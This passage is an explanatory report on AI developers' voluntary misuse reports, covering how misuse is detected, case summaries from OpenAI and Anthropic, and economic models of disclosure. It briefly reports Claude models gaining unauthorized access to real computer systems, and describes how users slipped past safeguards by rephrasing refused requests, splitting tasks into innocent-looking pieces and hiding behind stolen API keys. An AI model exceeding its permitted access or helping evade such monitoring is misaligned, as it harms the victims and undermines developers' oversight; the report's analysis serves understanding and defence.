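# Incentives created when AI developers voluntarily disclose misuse of their models

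## What are misuse reports, and why is publishing them a choice?

A misuse report is an AI developer's public account of misuse that it found and stopped. Misuse means using an AI model for a harmful purpose that the developer's rules forbid, such as running a romance scam through a chatbot or using a coding model to help break into a ministry's email. Developers often call these reports threat reports or threat intelligence reports. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published a series of them. For example, OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators used fake journalists and a fake think tank as cover.

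Few laws require developers to publish misuse reports, so most are voluntary disclosures. The developer found the misuse on its own systems, and often nobody else knows that its model was involved. By publishing, it reveals that a criminal or a spy found its product useful, and it isn't obvious why a company would do that.

### How a developer comes to see misuse

Most people use the leading AI models over the internet. Their requests go to computers that the developer runs or controls, where the model produces its answers. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. Some customers use it through an app or website, and others through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. In both cases the developer can look at the requests and answers.

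Claude reads and writes too much text for people to review all of it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) puts the volume in the trillions of tokens (fragments of words), so software checks it first. During conversations, Anthropic runs classifiers, which are versions of Claude each set up to detect one kind of rule-breaking. If a classifier detects an apparent attempt to write malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions that steer the model away from it, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the model from answering at all. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes similar tools, including blocklists and software that matches uploaded files against known harmful ones.

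A single message often looks innocent. Asking for help translating a love letter is normal, but asking four hundred times, each for a different recipient, suggests a romance scam. To catch such patterns, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for signs of misuse across an account.

After software flags a conversation at OpenAI, trained reviewers read it in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer look or is harmless. Anthropic also employs investigators to look for misuse that its automatic systems missed. They check for odd spikes in an account's activity, compare the company's data with outside reports, and watch the forums where hackers talk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls this work a "safety net". Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and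 March 2026, which it had found through a combination of automated safeguards and investigations.

The investigators then try to work out who is behind the activity, which is called attribution. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page promises this only "where the evidence allows", and the evidence is often circumstantial. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators judged that a small set of accounts probably belonged to people in mainland China. The users drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, but they wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters used on the mainland and were mostly active during mainland office hours.

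Then the developer bans the accounts. OpenAI may also close the same user's other accounts, and it hears appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. Most of those bans were presumably too routine to write up, but the figure suggests that developers publish only a small share of the misuse they stop.

Even a developer that hosts its model sees only what the user typed and what the model replied, and it usually has to guess at the rest of an operation. When OpenAI investigated a dating scam run from Cambodia, the scammers' messages suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Another user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit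 the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had edited the report elsewhere, OpenAI might never have seen any sign that the campaign went ahead.

### What the developer can do with a finding

After banning an account, the developer still has several decisions to make, and they affect different people. A hypothetical case illustrates this.

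Suppose a developer's investigators find eleven accounts used to write scripts for callers who pretend to work at the fraud desk of a small credit union. One user has pasted in the names and phone numbers of 300 of the credit union's members. The developer bans all eleven accounts.

After banning scammers, the company can choose not to publish anything. The only outsiders who then know about the ban are the scammers, who have lost little work and can sign up with a different company. This is common. OpenAI states that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, happen directly between the company and the user.

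A developer that finds misuse can report it to the police or another arm of government. The police can trace phone numbers and arrest people, which no AI company can do. But they may be busy or in the wrong country, and they have no particular reason to pass the details on to other AI developers. OpenAI's published threshold for notifying law enforcement about users who may be planning violence is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. That is a high bar, and the company says it reserves even the in-depth investigations that precede a notification for a limited subset of cases.

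It can tell other developers in private, so that they can search their own systems for the same scripts. According to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted it. The agreement is deliberately limited to flaws in models, threats directed at the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. A phone scam against a credit union doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so the developer in the example might have to contact its rivals some other way.

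The developer can warn the victims, either the credit union or the 300 people on the list. A warning helps those people more directly than any other step, but it does nothing for members of the next credit union, whose names are on a list the developer has never seen.

The developer can also publish. The other credit unions can then learn of the trick, as can banks, researchers, reporters and developers outside any private arrangement. If the report includes indicators of compromise, technical traces of an attack such as addresses or file fingerprints, security teams anywhere can search for them. But the report also reaches legislators, investors, customers choosing between AI suppliers, and the lawyer of a member who lost her savings. It reaches the scammers too, who may be able to work out what gave them away. The private steps let the developer decide who hears about the misuse, but publishing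 does not, and most of the possible rewards and penalties for publishing come from readers the developer did not choose.

A developer can take several of these steps at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" and then published a selection of cases. Anthropic says it published them because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services, and it hopes other developers will recognize similar patterns on their own platforms. It chose the most notable and novel cases and doesn't present them as typical.

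### Models that anyone can download

All of this depends on the developer hosting the model, and some developers release their models' weights for others to run. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access levels, from models that no outsider can use, through models available by API, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, to open-weight models that users can download and run on their own computers, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

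When someone runs a downloaded copy of a model, the conversation never reaches the developer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit how fast a customer sends requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that hosting also lets a company check who its customers are. Developers of open-weight models don't dispute the loss. The Chinese company Z.AI, which releases such models, co-wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the safety organization Concordia AI. The framework states that developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse,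 or trace misuse to its source once the weights are released.

So these developers have little to report, but their silence doesn't mean their models aren't being misused. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Outsiders have to discover such misuse, sometimes by luck. For example, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with the writing in status reports, which mentioned locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models. The public learned of this from OpenAI, a competitor.

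The same company can host some models and release the weights of others. OpenAI hosts GPT-5 and has also released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5 but generally cannot monitor what they do with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b. As a result, a company that hosts its models, looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds can seem to have more criminals among its users than a company that has no way to look.

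### What a misuse report is not

People often discuss misuse reports together with four other kinds of bad news about software and AI, but the rules and incentives differ for each.

In a model incident, a model causes harm or takes unauthorized action that no user asked for. This differs from misuse, in which a person wants the harm and the model helps. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI also reports such incidents separately from misuse. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models. It separately monitors whether its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) follow the user's instructions properly, and its *Misalignment monitoring* page says that a flag from this system does not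 establish that the user broke a rule. The difference between model incidents and misuse matters for penalties because the developer can point to a user who chose the harm only in cases of misuse. A lawsuit or investigation over a model incident is therefore only indirect evidence about how courts and regulators might treat misuse.

A software vulnerability is a flaw, usually fixable, that lets someone make a system do what its makers meant to prevent. Misuse may involve no flaw. In one scam that OpenAI described, fraudsters posing as lawyers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their victims, and translating well is not a flaw that OpenAI could patch. AI vendors' disclosure policies reflect this difference. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) surveyed these policies and found that they concentrate on technical categories such as data leakage and faulty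 authentication, and that OpenAI treated misinformation as "strictly out of scope" because such problems are not standalone vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities and misuse overlap when a user gets past a model's refusals with a prompt designed to do so, known as a jailbreak. The prompt exploits a weakness in the model, and whatever the user then does with the answer may be misuse.

In a data breach, someone gets hold of personal data that an organization was supposed to protect. Misuse of an AI model can cause a breach, but normally at an organization other than the model's developer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes data thieves who used Claude and got into one airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. The passengers had entrusted their data to the airline, so the breach was the airline's, although the thieves were Anthropic customers who were breaking its rules.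 Laws that require companies to notify people of a breach generally apply to the organization that held the data.

Developers publish safety test results with a new model, usually in a document called a system card. Before release, their staff and partners act as attackers to learn what a malicious user might be able to do. While testing a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, for example, Anthropic concluded that it could help people send more spam, and built new detection methods before launch, when no one had yet used it for that. A misuse report describes what people actually did with a product already on sale, and some of that misuse may have harmed people who can sue.

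### Who gains from publishing?

Two questions follow, and they can have different answers. The first is whether publishing helps or hurts the developer that does it, in court and with regulators, customers, and the public. The second is whether publishing leads to more disclosure overall or less.

Other developers may follow those that publish if doing so earns trust, but they may disclose less if it mainly brings lawsuits and bad headlines. Without openly refusing to publish, they could write vaguer reports, share only through private channels, or spend less on looking for misuse, since a company can't disclose misuse it never found. The Frontier Model Forum warns that private sharing between companies quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Its members have an interest in making this warning because they would benefit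 from legal protection, but the concern is reasonable and should apply more strongly to public reports.

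## What have developers published, and what do the reports leave out?

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first misuse report together on February 14, 2024, after cutting off five hacking groups that they linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In May, OpenAI published its own report on five influence operations. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) noted that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and rates how far an influence operation spreads beyond the accounts its operators control. That October, OpenAI covered both hackers and influence operations in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024).

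Google and Anthropic began publishing misuse reports in early 2025. Google wrote about government-backed hackers using its Gemini model, and Anthropic wrote about a commercial service that ran influence campaigns for clients. In June, OpenAI welcomed its competitors' reports and described ten cases of its own in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its October report of the same title (2025) also covered people who use several companies' models.

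In 2026 OpenAI began to publish fewer cases at a time. Its February report covered seven. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) covered two, both from China. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, covered one scam network in Cambodia, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, covered one campaign built around a supposed research institute. The October report on "false front" operations covered two. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), one of them involved a research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

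Those four publications contain six cases, one fewer than the February report alone, so the number of publications is a poor guide to how much OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI also reissues cases as separate web pages. *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), dated nine days before the report it comes from, repeats one of the two June cases, so anyone counting pages would count that case twice.

Anthropic's 2026 publications also differ in kind. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published in June, is a statistical study of the 832 banned accounts. In September, the company published a long collection of cases.

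Disclosures of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities, are a borderline case. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tied more than 15,000 accounts to one such campaign. Distillation mainly harms the stronger model's developer, but Anthropic treats it as misuse, and the table below includes it.

| Date | Developer | Main subject |
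|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Five state-linked hacking groups |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Five influence operations |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | State-linked hackers and influence operations |
| January 2025 | Google | Government-backed groups using Gemini |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Eight case studies, including surveillance and scams |
| February 2025 | Microsoft | A network that hijacked customers' access to hosted models to make abusive images |
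| March 2025 | Anthropic | A commercial influence service |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Ten cases |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Several cases, including data extortion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Influence, hacking and other cases |
| November 2025 | Google | Hackers using Gemini, and malware that calls on AI models |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | One suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign |
| February 2026 | Google | Hackers using Gemini, and attempts to distill it |
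| February 2026 | OpenAI | Seven cases |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 832 banned accounts, analyzed by Guru and colleagues |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Two Chinese influence campaigns |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | One scam network |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | One Russian influence campaign |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Cases in seven areas of harm |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | A distillation campaign |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Two "false front" influence operations |

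### Which developers have published nothing

Meta isn't in the table, although it published threat reports long before OpenAI did. Those reports concern networks of fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta doesn't appear to have published one about misuse of its own AI models.

Microsoft also publishes a lot about hacking, but mostly as a security company that sees attacks from the victim's side. In July 2026 it described a method of infecting people's devices through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later Anthropic reported that suspected Russian spies who used this method had been using Claude for much of their work. Only Anthropic's account is a misuse report in the sense used here.

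Among large American developers, xAI, which makes Grok, is the clearest example of a company that doesn't appear to have published any misuse reports. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI don't appear to have published any either. It's hard to be certain, because a company might report misuse only to the police, or post a notice that few outsiders read.

These Chinese companies release model weights, but that explains only part of their silence, since they also run hosted services. They may also have a political reason, because many of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic trace to China seem to serve Chinese police or security agencies. A Chinese company that exposed such a user would expose part of its own government.

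Reports by American developers may have a similar gap. None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report came from the United States, although one of them targeted American readers. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic found no American operations or found some and didn't include them.

### Inside three of the reports

Anthropic's September 2026 report has the widest scope. It covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Besides the nine influence operations, it describes six weapons cases (three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen). The users include suspected state spies, commercial spyware vendors and a lone French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 organizations, mostly in or around European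 politics. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's less powerful lines of models. Only one case, of distillation, involved the more capable Fable or Mythos class.

A case from Mali shows how much one account can matter. A subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It can write a dossier on any phone number, and the user had the warrant requirement removed from that component. Anthropic banned the user and set up new detection, but it acknowledges that the ban didn't affect the platform, which runs on its owner's computers with a local model.

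Most of Anthropic's cases end with a ban and better detection, but what it shared with others varies more. Anthropic published a sample of the addresses in a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites, and offers the full list separately. When it banned accounts linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to leak it, Anthropic contacted authorities, other companies and the victims. The case study on a Chinese project to intercept torpedoes mentions a ban and improved safeguards, but doesn't mention Anthropic telling anyone.

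OpenAI's February 2026 report is narrower. Two of its seven cases are scams, one looks like an attempt by people in China to recruit American officials and analysts as sources, and four are influence operations. Each case study describes who the users were, how they behaved, what they got from the model and what came of it. OpenAI generally refers to ChatGPT or its API rather than a particular model version. It does mention other companies' products, such as Google's Gemini, which a pro-Russian writer also seems to have used to make images.

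The report is most informative where OpenAI traces ChatGPT's output across the internet. In one case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, produced seven short posts with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, posted by an account with 827, had 57. OpenAI reasonably concludes that the audience mattered more than the AI. This is a rare attempt to work out how much difference a model made.

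OpenAI banned the accounts in each case. Its report is less specific than Anthropic's about what information OpenAI passed on, and in the scam cases OpenAI makes only a general commitment to work with industry and authorities. OpenAI credits Meta with providing the lead that started the investigation of the pro-Russian writer and with banning the Facebook pages that carried the writer's work.

Guru and colleagues summarized what each of 832 accounts had done, then matched the summaries against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. Their report doesn't describe most of the accounts individually. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in. Four-fifths had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

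The study also scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. So an account can score fairly high even with no known victim. Defenders can use the score to decide which accounts deserve attention, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Anthropic used the results to improve its detection and shared some with the telecom company Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches. Guru and colleagues removed details that could identify users, which makes the study safer to publish but means outsiders can't check how they scored any particular account.

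### How many cases out of how many?

Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical. That is sensible for warning other companies about new tactics, but it doesn't show what most misuse looks like.

What counts as one case varies. One of Anthropic's cases covers three separate operations by Chinese police and security bodies. Another covers one person in Bangladesh with 29 accounts who produced fake news for rural voters. The Mali case involves a single subscriber, a consultant whose platform can monitor a whole country's phones. Counting accounts instead would make the Bangladesh case look 29 times as important as the Mali one.

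Besides novelty, a developer's own interests might influence which cases it publishes. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes two campaigns that drew almost no attention. One spread the claim that AI data centers raise ordinary people's electricity bills, and the other was connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI argues that the campaigns matter because they show what Chinese operators are trying out. It may be right, but it also needs data centers and has a reputation to defend. Without a list of the cases OpenAI left out, readers can't tell how much these interests influenced its selection.

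The 832 accounts come closest to a dataset, but Anthropic selected them too. Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, and they don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned for hacking overall. That number can't be worked out from Anthropic's published total, which combines bans for every kind of violation.

Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They present this under the finding that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. But the share can rise even if the number of such accounts falls, and they don't say how many of the accounts came from each half. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

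The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose from roughly 1 to 2 in the first half to about 1.3 to 1 in the second. If the users themselves hadn't changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a lot for six months, so some of the rise probably reflects a real change in users, though the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

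Even a complete list of bans would depend on what the developer judged to be misuse. In October 2025, OpenAI described a "gray zone" of activity that could be innocent or abusive. A request for help automating a browser, for example, could come from a scammer or from someone who tests websites. A developer that readily bans such users will report more misuse than one that hesitates to ban them, even if their users behave identically.

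### Why caught cases can't measure misuse

These reports include only cases that a developer found and acted on. The number of published cases therefore depends on three factors that readers can't see separately: how many people misuse the model, what share of them the developer catches, and what share of those it decides to write up.

Suppose 1,000 people are misusing one company's model. The company catches 100 of them and publishes ten cases. A second company has 100 such users, catches 50 and also publishes ten cases. Their reports would look equally alarming or reassuring, but the first company would still have 900 undetected misusers and the second would have 50.

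The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a developer publishes ten cases one year and twenty the next, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have hired more investigators or become more willing to publish. A fall in cases is just as hard to interpret, because a developer that stopped looking for misuse would also report fewer cases.

The users a developer misses probably also differ from those it catches, perhaps by being better at hiding. In Anthropic's cases, the French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, and mixed the requests in with those of the keys' owners. Someone affiliated with ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks. Others split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic eventually caught all these people, but its reports would not include anyone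 who used the same methods well enough to avoid detection.

Tips from outsiders are further evidence of gaps. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group contacted it, and it found a Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. In each case somebody else noticed the operation first, though the developers might have found it later on their own.

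Such tips could help measure what developers miss. If journalists and other companies independently found 40 operations that used a model, and its developer had already banned 30 of them, that would suggest the developer catches roughly three-quarters of the operations that outsiders notice. A developer could also pay testers to imitate misuse and count how often it caught them. However, the three reports described above mention outside tips only as the starting points of individual cases, and none includes an estimate of the share of misuse that goes undetected.

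### What "disrupted" means

The reports may also overstate how fully the actors were stopped. In its section on weapons, Anthropic says it calls an operation disrupted when it has banned every account it could link to the actor. This definition covers only Claude accounts, and the actor may have other tools.

A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles used Claude to write guidance software. They test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned them, but they had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

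Users also come back after a developer exposes them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russia-based influence operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024. A year later, the operation was trying to use OpenAI's models again, along with other companies' AI tools to make videos. After banning the Bangladeshi fake-news producer, Anthropic said it expected new accounts and had built ways to detect them.

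### How long publication takes

Developers may publish a case of misuse months after they discover it. If an AI company discovers a scam in March, a bank's security team that could use the details in April may not get them until autumn. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes operations that the company stopped as early as December 2025, about nine months earlier. It also describes activity from a year before the report. On September 11, 2025, the French agency's fake news sites posted nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic took as a sign of coordination.

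Developers disclosed other cases more quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account linked to a commercial surveillance vendor, and it described the case in September. OpenAI published its report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi about four months after the user first asked ChatGPT for help. Its report on the Russian research institute, published on August 25, mentions checking the institute's website on July 17.

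Developers seldom give the dates on which they found a user and closed the account, so readers usually can't work out a full timeline. OpenAI, for example, says only that it disrupted the Cambodian scam network "earlier this year". Readers can't tell whether OpenAI took months to notice the scammers or caught them quickly and was slow to write the report. A delay in noticing is much worse for the scammers' victims than a delay in reporting.

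Some delay before publication is reasonable, because investigators need time to trace fake accounts on other sites and the police may not want to alert a suspect. The delay does less damage if the developer has already warned victims and other companies privately, but the reports rarely give dates for those warnings either.

### What happened to the victims

Developers often know little about what happened to the people their users targeted. Anthropic says that it loses visibility into influence operations once they go live, and then relies on public reporting and data from other platforms.

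Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale. Anthropic put one of its nine operations in Category 4, three in Category 3, three in Category 2 and one in Category 1. It didn't rate the ninth, which fed Russian state media. OpenAI rated the Russian "false front" operation Category 5, its first at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These ratings describe how far material spread, not whether anyone believed it or voted differently because of it.

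Fraud has no comparable scale, and the figures are less reliable. OpenAI estimated that the dating scam in its February report was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but the estimate rests mainly on what the scammers wrote. The report also reproduces a scammer's letter demanding 20.5 million Indonesian rupiah and converts this to $12,000. The sum was worth about $1,200 at the time, so this small mistake makes the harm to that victim look ten times as large.

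The information on data theft is firmer. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They put it on a public website to pressure the provider into paying. Anthropic doesn't name the provider, perhaps to avoid harming it further, so people whose card numbers were in the files can't learn from the report that they are affected.

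The effects of surveillance are even harder to trace. A Chinese police academy student got Claude to help write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive summons. Anthropic reports what the student asked for, but what the authorities did to those ten people is unknown.

### Where the safeguards failed

Anthropic is fairly open about some failures. Claude at first refused the police academy student's request, then complied when the student rephrased it. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic also says its safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the Yemeni group's requests and let through many of an Iranian unit's requests for surveillance tools.

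Anthropic's report gives a refusal rate in one case. When an Iranian user who was building malware made openly malicious requests, which are the easier kind to catch, Claude refused nine out of ten. The safeguards did worse when the user broke the work into smaller pieces, but Anthropic gives no figure for that. The omission matters because most of the reported users who succeeded didn't ask openly.

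OpenAI's February report gives refusals more prominence than failures. Its summary mentions that ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. The report also includes a picture of a counterfeit New York State Bar Association membership card that scammers posing as lawyers made with OpenAI's models, but it doesn't explain why the model produced the card or how many others it made before the ban.

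## When does a rational developer disclose bad news about itself?

A developer that finds misuse knows something its customers, regulators and rivals don't, and it can show them the evidence or keep quiet. Economists have studied this kind of choice since around 1980, mostly in companies that sell goods or shares. They usually assume the company is rational in the narrow sense that it does whatever it expects will benefit it most. Real developers may also publish because their staff want to protect people. But even with good intentions, a practice that loses a company money every time probably won't spread, so it's useful to know when a purely selfish developer would disclose.

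### Why silence can look like the worst news

Under some conditions, selfish companies would disclose nearly everything even if no law required it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the buyer can't see inside but knows the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and demand compensation. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

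A seller with any apples therefore does best by printing the true number. Economists call this process unraveling, because one group of sellers after another gives up silence, starting with those who have the best news. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grades run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, everyone will expect the rest to average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by revealing theirs too. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, which leads another group to reveal their grades, and so on down to 2.0.

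In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who can hide data about a product but can't misstate it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming any hidden data is very unfavorable, so the salesman reveals everything.

If this argument applied to AI, outsiders would assume that a developer's unpublished misuse records were as bad as possible, and every developer except the one with the worst records would gain by publishing. Yet several large developers have published nothing, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must fail. Grossman assumed that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers can check what the seller tells them. Milgrom pointed out that his result requires a buyer who can tell when the seller is withholding information.

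Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to review only some of the data. The salesman picks the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. Readers of a collection of misuse cases are in a similar position, except that they don't know how many cases the developer left out.

### When outsiders can't tell what a developer knows

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers hold back information that would change their company's share price but not its earnings. A manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it, so investors can't tell companies withholding bad news from companies with no news.

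An invented example shows how much developers can hide. Suppose outsiders who saw all of a developer's evidence would rate its safety from 0 to 100, and developers' ratings are spread evenly over that range. Each developer holds evidence with probability q. Outsiders know q but not which developers have evidence. A developer without evidence has to stay silent. A developer with evidence publishes it if the resulting rating would be at least t, the rating outsiders give to silent developers. Outsiders aren't fooled on average, so t must equal the true average rating of silent developers.

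Take 1,000 developers and let q be 0.5. The 500 without evidence have an average rating of 50. Among the 500 with evidence, the share rated below t is t/100, and their average rating is t/2. So:

t = (500 × 50 + 500 × t/100 × t/2) / (500 + 500 × t/100)

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4. As a check, about 207 developers with evidence would be rated below 41.4, and their average is 20.7. Adding them to the 500 developers without evidence gives a silent group of 707 with an average rating of 41.4. None of the 207 wants to publish, because publishing would lower its rating.

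If q rises to 0.9, the equation becomes 9t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, and t falls to about 24. Only 100 developers now lack evidence, while 216 are hiding it, so about two-thirds of silent developers are hiding something. When q was 0.5, most silent developers had no evidence to disclose. At 0.99, t is only about 9. So the more confident outsiders are that developers have looked for misuse, the harder it is for a developer to hide bad news by staying silent.

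How well this describes AI depends on what outsiders want to know. They can be nearly certain that a large company hosting a popular model has found some misuse, so the company can't credibly claim to know of none. But they seldom know whether it has found a particular scam. A developer that only releases weights can credibly claim to know of no misuse, so its silence is hardly suspicious.

### When disclosure is costly

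In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, the manager stays silent for a different reason. Everyone knows the manager has information, but disclosing it is costly. According to the summary in Zhu's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015), the manager discloses news above some threshold of quality and withholds the rest.

Suppose, in the ratings example, that every developer has evidence and that publishing it costs the equivalent of 10 rating points. A developer rated 20 would be left with 10 after publishing. If everyone rated below 20 stays silent, the silent group also averages 10, so the developer rated 20 does equally well either way. In general, the rating above which developers publish is twice the cost. If publishing cost 50 points or more, nobody would publish.

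A misuse report takes investigators' time and legal review, may lead to lawsuits, and may show scammers how the developer caught them. Smith argues that when managers clearly have information, disclosure costs are the more likely reason for their silence. By that reasoning, costs probably explain the silence of large companies that host their own models, such as xAI and Alibaba, better than ignorance does.

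*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two explanations. In its model, each company has its own cost of disclosing, which outsiders can't observe. A company with no evidence behaves like one whose cost is infinite. Hidden costs seem realistic for AI, since a developer might stay silent because the police asked it to wait or because a victim would be easy to identify. Outsiders can't distinguish those reasons from embarrassment, so a developer with an embarrassing case can stay silent and benefit from their uncertainty.

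Bertomeu and colleagues also show that disclosure costs don't always lead to some silence, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, outsiders will mark down a silent company so heavily that even companies with poor news would rather pay to disclose it. So a developer might lose more by staying silent if outsiders came to think it could be concealing a catastrophe.

In a test of the model on companies' earnings forecasts, many of the disclosures were bad news, which is hard to explain with simpler models. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they reveal bad news late. Such a manager mainly weighs disclosing bad news now against having someone else reveal it later.

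### A threshold for disclosing

A developer deciding whether to publish a case of misuse can compare its expected losses from publishing and from staying silent. If it publishes, it suffers some loss from lawsuits, bad headlines and departing customers, and gives away information that rivals or criminals can use, but it may gain some reputation for vigilance and honesty. If it stays silent, it loses nothing unless the misuse surfaces anyway, for example through a journalist or a police investigation, which happens with probability p. It then loses more than it would have by publishing, because it also appears to have covered something up.

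The developer should disclose if:

p > (loss from disclosing + information given away − reputational gain) / loss if exposed after silence

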